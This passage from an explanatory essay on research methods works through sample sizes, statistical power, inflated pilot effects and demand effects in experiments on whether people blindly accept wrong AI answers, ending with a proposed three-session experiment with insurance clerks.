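A hypothetical study shows how much 180 people can reveal. Suppose there are two groups of 90, each person sees ten wrong answers, and the groups blindly accept 40% and 20% of them. Ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who is careless once tends to be careless again. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the 900 answers in each group are worth only

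900 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 321

independent answers. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimated difference typically lies from the true one, is then

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 321 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 321) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point fall runs from about 13 to 27 points. A researcher who treated all the answers as independent would calculate a standard error of only 2.1 points.

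The correlation of 0.2 is realistic. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed it when planning their experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, found that 21% of the variation in whether users questioned an answer came from differences between conversations.

Because of this correlation, recruiting more people helps more than giving each person more questions. Doubling the number of participants would cut the standard error to 2.5 points, while doubling the number of wrong answers per person would cut it only to 3.3.

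This precision is enough to detect a fall in blind acceptance from 40% to 20%. But if blind acceptance fell from 10% to 5%, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 1 to 9 percentage points, so the effect might be substantial or negligible.

Testing the role of the signal is much harder. Suppose the same 180 people are split into four groups of 45, with or without marks and with or without the package of feedback and points. Suppose also that the package cuts blind acceptance from 40% to 20% when people see the marks, and from 40% to 30% when they don't. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 10 points, with a standard error of about 7 points.

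The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect because the interaction compares four small groups instead of two large ones, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The "16 times" applies when the interaction is also half as large as the main effect. The standard error is then four times as large relative to the effect, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

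The right multiple depends on the shape of the interaction, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also notes. If the package had no effect without the marks, the interaction would be 20 points, and the study would have a 77% chance of finding it statistically significant. For the 10-point interaction, the chance is 28%. Raising that chance to the usual target of 80% would take about 750 people.

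### Why early results overstate effects

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a true effect. When power is low, the studies that do detect an effect usually overestimate it. In the example with the 10-point interaction, an estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 14 points, so the study either misses the effect or overestimates it by at least 40%. Its significant estimates would average about 19 points, nearly twice the true effect.

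Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) measured this exaggeration in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* by simulating large numbers of clinical trials. For a medium-sized effect, significant estimates averaged 2.86 times the true effect at 10% power, 1.41 times at 50% and 1.13 times at 80%. This exaggeration arises even without misconduct when journals prefer significant results or researchers give up on pilots that find nothing.

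The missing numbers determine how much selection for significant results could have inflated the effect in the pilot by Doula and colleagues. If blind acceptance fell by 20 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, the result is so far above the threshold for significance that selection would hardly have inflated it. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the true effect could easily be smaller than the reported one. Findings about subgroups or particular kinds of signal would deserve more suspicion because they would rest on fewer people.

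A pilot's result is a poor guide to how large the next study should be. If the insurer relied on the 20-point fall, it would calculate that 44 clerks are enough for 80% power. But if the effect in its office is only 10 points, a study with 44 clerks has a 26% chance of detecting it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes because they are too small.

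A pilot can also find effects too small to be useful for choosing a sample size. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) originally planned to base its sample size on the effects in its pilot, but these were close to zero, so the formula gave an unrealistically large number. The study instead used a sample that could detect differences large enough to matter, and reported the change of plan.

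*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) recommends starting from the smallest difference worth finding, which is chosen by judgement rather than statistics. For the insurer, that choice depends partly on money. Each percentage point off the clerks' lapse rate saves about 0.011 per draft, so if feedback and audits cost 0.05 per draft, they must cut the lapse rate by about 5 points to break even. On the same assumptions as before, detecting a fall from 40% to 35% with 80% power would take about 820 people.

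Sim also warns against using a pilot's estimated effect to decide whether to run the main study. He cites simulations in which researchers went ahead whenever the pilot's estimate exceeded the smallest effect that mattered. They went ahead 19% of the time when the treatment did nothing, and gave up 19% of the time when the true effect was twice that threshold.

A pilot is better at estimating the other numbers a larger study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists recruitment, retention, the variability of outcomes and the correlation within groups. According to *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, 60 to 100 people in one group is a reasonable sample for estimating how often an event occurs. If Doula and colleagues' comparison group had about 90 people, it could give a useful estimate of how often people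 blindly accept wrong answers when they get no feedback or points.

### How a laboratory can inflate checking

Participants in an experiment often guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. In a study on verification, showing participants a message after each wrong answer and deducting points for accepting that answer makes the purpose fairly obvious. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because only one group gets these hints.

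The screen can also encourage checking. Villavicencio and colleagues put a web search panel next to each question and included links in the AI's answers. They suggest that these prominent tools, the medical subject, and people's knowledge that chatbots make mistakes may all have drawn attention to verification. A clerk who has to open another program and find the right policy might check much less.

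Some designs fix the amount of checking. In *U-Lens* (2026), a study of a tool for handling uncertainty in long AI answers, participants had to use five "verification credits" on each answer before they could submit their work. Such a design can't show whether a display makes people check more, but it is well suited to measuring selectivity because participants differ only in where they use their checks.

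High error rates also distort results by making indiscriminate checking look more useful than it is. Half of the AI's answers in the medical-question experiment were wrong, which gave researchers plenty of errors to study. If half of all drafts were wrong in the clerk example, checking a random draft would prevent an average loss of 4, for a net gain of 3. At the example's actual error rate of 15.5%, the net gain is only 0.24. A display that made people check everything would therefore look very effective in an experiment with many errors, even though it would barely help the clerk.

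Researchers don't need such high error rates to get precise results. At a 15.5% error rate, about five of 32 drafts are wrong. With five wrong drafts per person instead of ten, the standard error in the two-group study rises only from 3.5 to 4.0 points.

Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify how users replied to chatbots in 489,283 real exchanges that the users had shared publicly or agreed to release. In about three quarters of these, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

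The ratio of checking to accepting was only 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers. This small difference is consistent with Doula and colleagues' view that a signal shapes behaviour through the consequences attached to it, since ordinary chats have no points and little systematic feedback. But it may also be that the chatbots' hedges were a poor guide to their errors and users had learned to ignore them. The hedges were also not randomly assigned, so the 10% may partly reflect the kinds of questions that prompt hedging.

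These figures are not directly comparable to checking rates in experiments. The records don't show whether a user opened a link or looked something up elsewhere, so someone who checked carefully and found no error would probably count as accepting. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a much weaker check than calling the airline.

The same data show how easily researchers can mistake differences between people or tasks for a habit. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than users who had accepted it. But comparisons within the same conversation estimated this difference at between −2.9 and +7.6 points, depending on the method and conversation length. Most of the apparent persistence arose because some conversations contained more questioning throughout, as technical ones often do. An experiment has to follow how each person changes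 to show that a mechanism forms habits.

### The next experiment

A better experiment would vary the marks, the per-item feedback and the scoring rule separately, with each either present or absent, for a total of eight groups. Participants would process insurance drafts with the accuracy and costs of the running example. Those under the scoring rule would lose 1 point for each check and 10 for each error they let through, while the rest would earn a flat fee. A check should take some time in every group, so that people on the flat fee also have a reason to skip it.

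At the start, everyone should learn how accurate the drafts are, and those with marks should learn the accuracy of each mark. A perfectly rational participant who cares only about pay and time would then act as follows:

| Participant's conditions | Best policy | Expected cost per draft | Wrong drafts accepted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, with or without marks | Accept everything | 1.55 | 100% |
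| Points but no marks | Check everything | 1.31 | 0% |
| Points and marks | Check only "low" drafts | 0.89 | 23% |

Adding marks to the points improves people's decisions but raises blind acceptance of wrong drafts from 0% to 23%. The main measures should therefore be the total cost per draft and the difference in checking rates between "low" and "high" drafts. In the groups without marks, the researchers would record the mark each draft would have had.

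The experiment could run over three sessions on different days. Each session would include 65 drafts, about ten of them wrong. The first session would measure the effects of marks, feedback and points while the AI's accuracy stays constant.

In the second session, the accuracy of "high" drafts would fall from 95% to 60% for half of the participants in each group. The researchers should warn everyone beforehand that accuracy may change, but not say when. People with marks and points would now do better to check the "high" drafts too, but only those with feedback can easily discover this. Suppose people with feedback learn as in the Beta model, treat the stated 95% as equal to experience with 20 drafts, and saw about 45 "high" drafts in the first session, 95% of them right. They should then start checking after about 18 of the worse drafts. People without feedback should keep accepting them.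 The other half, whose AI stays the same, would show how much checking changes through boredom or practice alone.

In the third session, no one would receive feedback or points. Because some groups had only one of the two before, the researchers could see which loss changes how people check. If people who had only points stop checking, the incentive was sustaining their behaviour. If people who had both keep checking mainly the "low" drafts, they have formed a habit or care about accuracy for its own sake. The clearest evidence would come from participants whose AI had not changed in the second session.

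With about 750 participants, the first session would have roughly 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction in blind acceptance between any two of the three features. A test of whether all three features depend on one another would have twice the standard error, so it could detect only a very large effect. If people failed the screening and attention checks at the same rate as in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, who excluded 83 of 275, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,100. They would need a separate power calculation for total cost, and a pilot could estimate how much that cost varies.

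The researchers should publish their main measures, sample size, rules for excluding participants and planned comparisons before collecting data. Eight groups, three sessions and several measures of reliance give them many chances to find a statistically significant result by luck. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that studies registered in advance tend to find smaller effects and more often find none. Registration also separates tests of predictions from patterns noticed afterwards, which researchers can still report as ideas for later work.

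Testing for an equilibrium would take another experiment, in which some participants play the provider, choose the marks and earn a fee for each draft accepted unread.

A trial with real clerks should come after laboratory experiments have shown which parts of the package work. The insurer should assign whole teams to each version, because clerks copy their colleagues. It should also audit a random sample of drafts in every team, including those nobody opened. Otherwise, teams that check more would find more errors and appear to have a worse AI.
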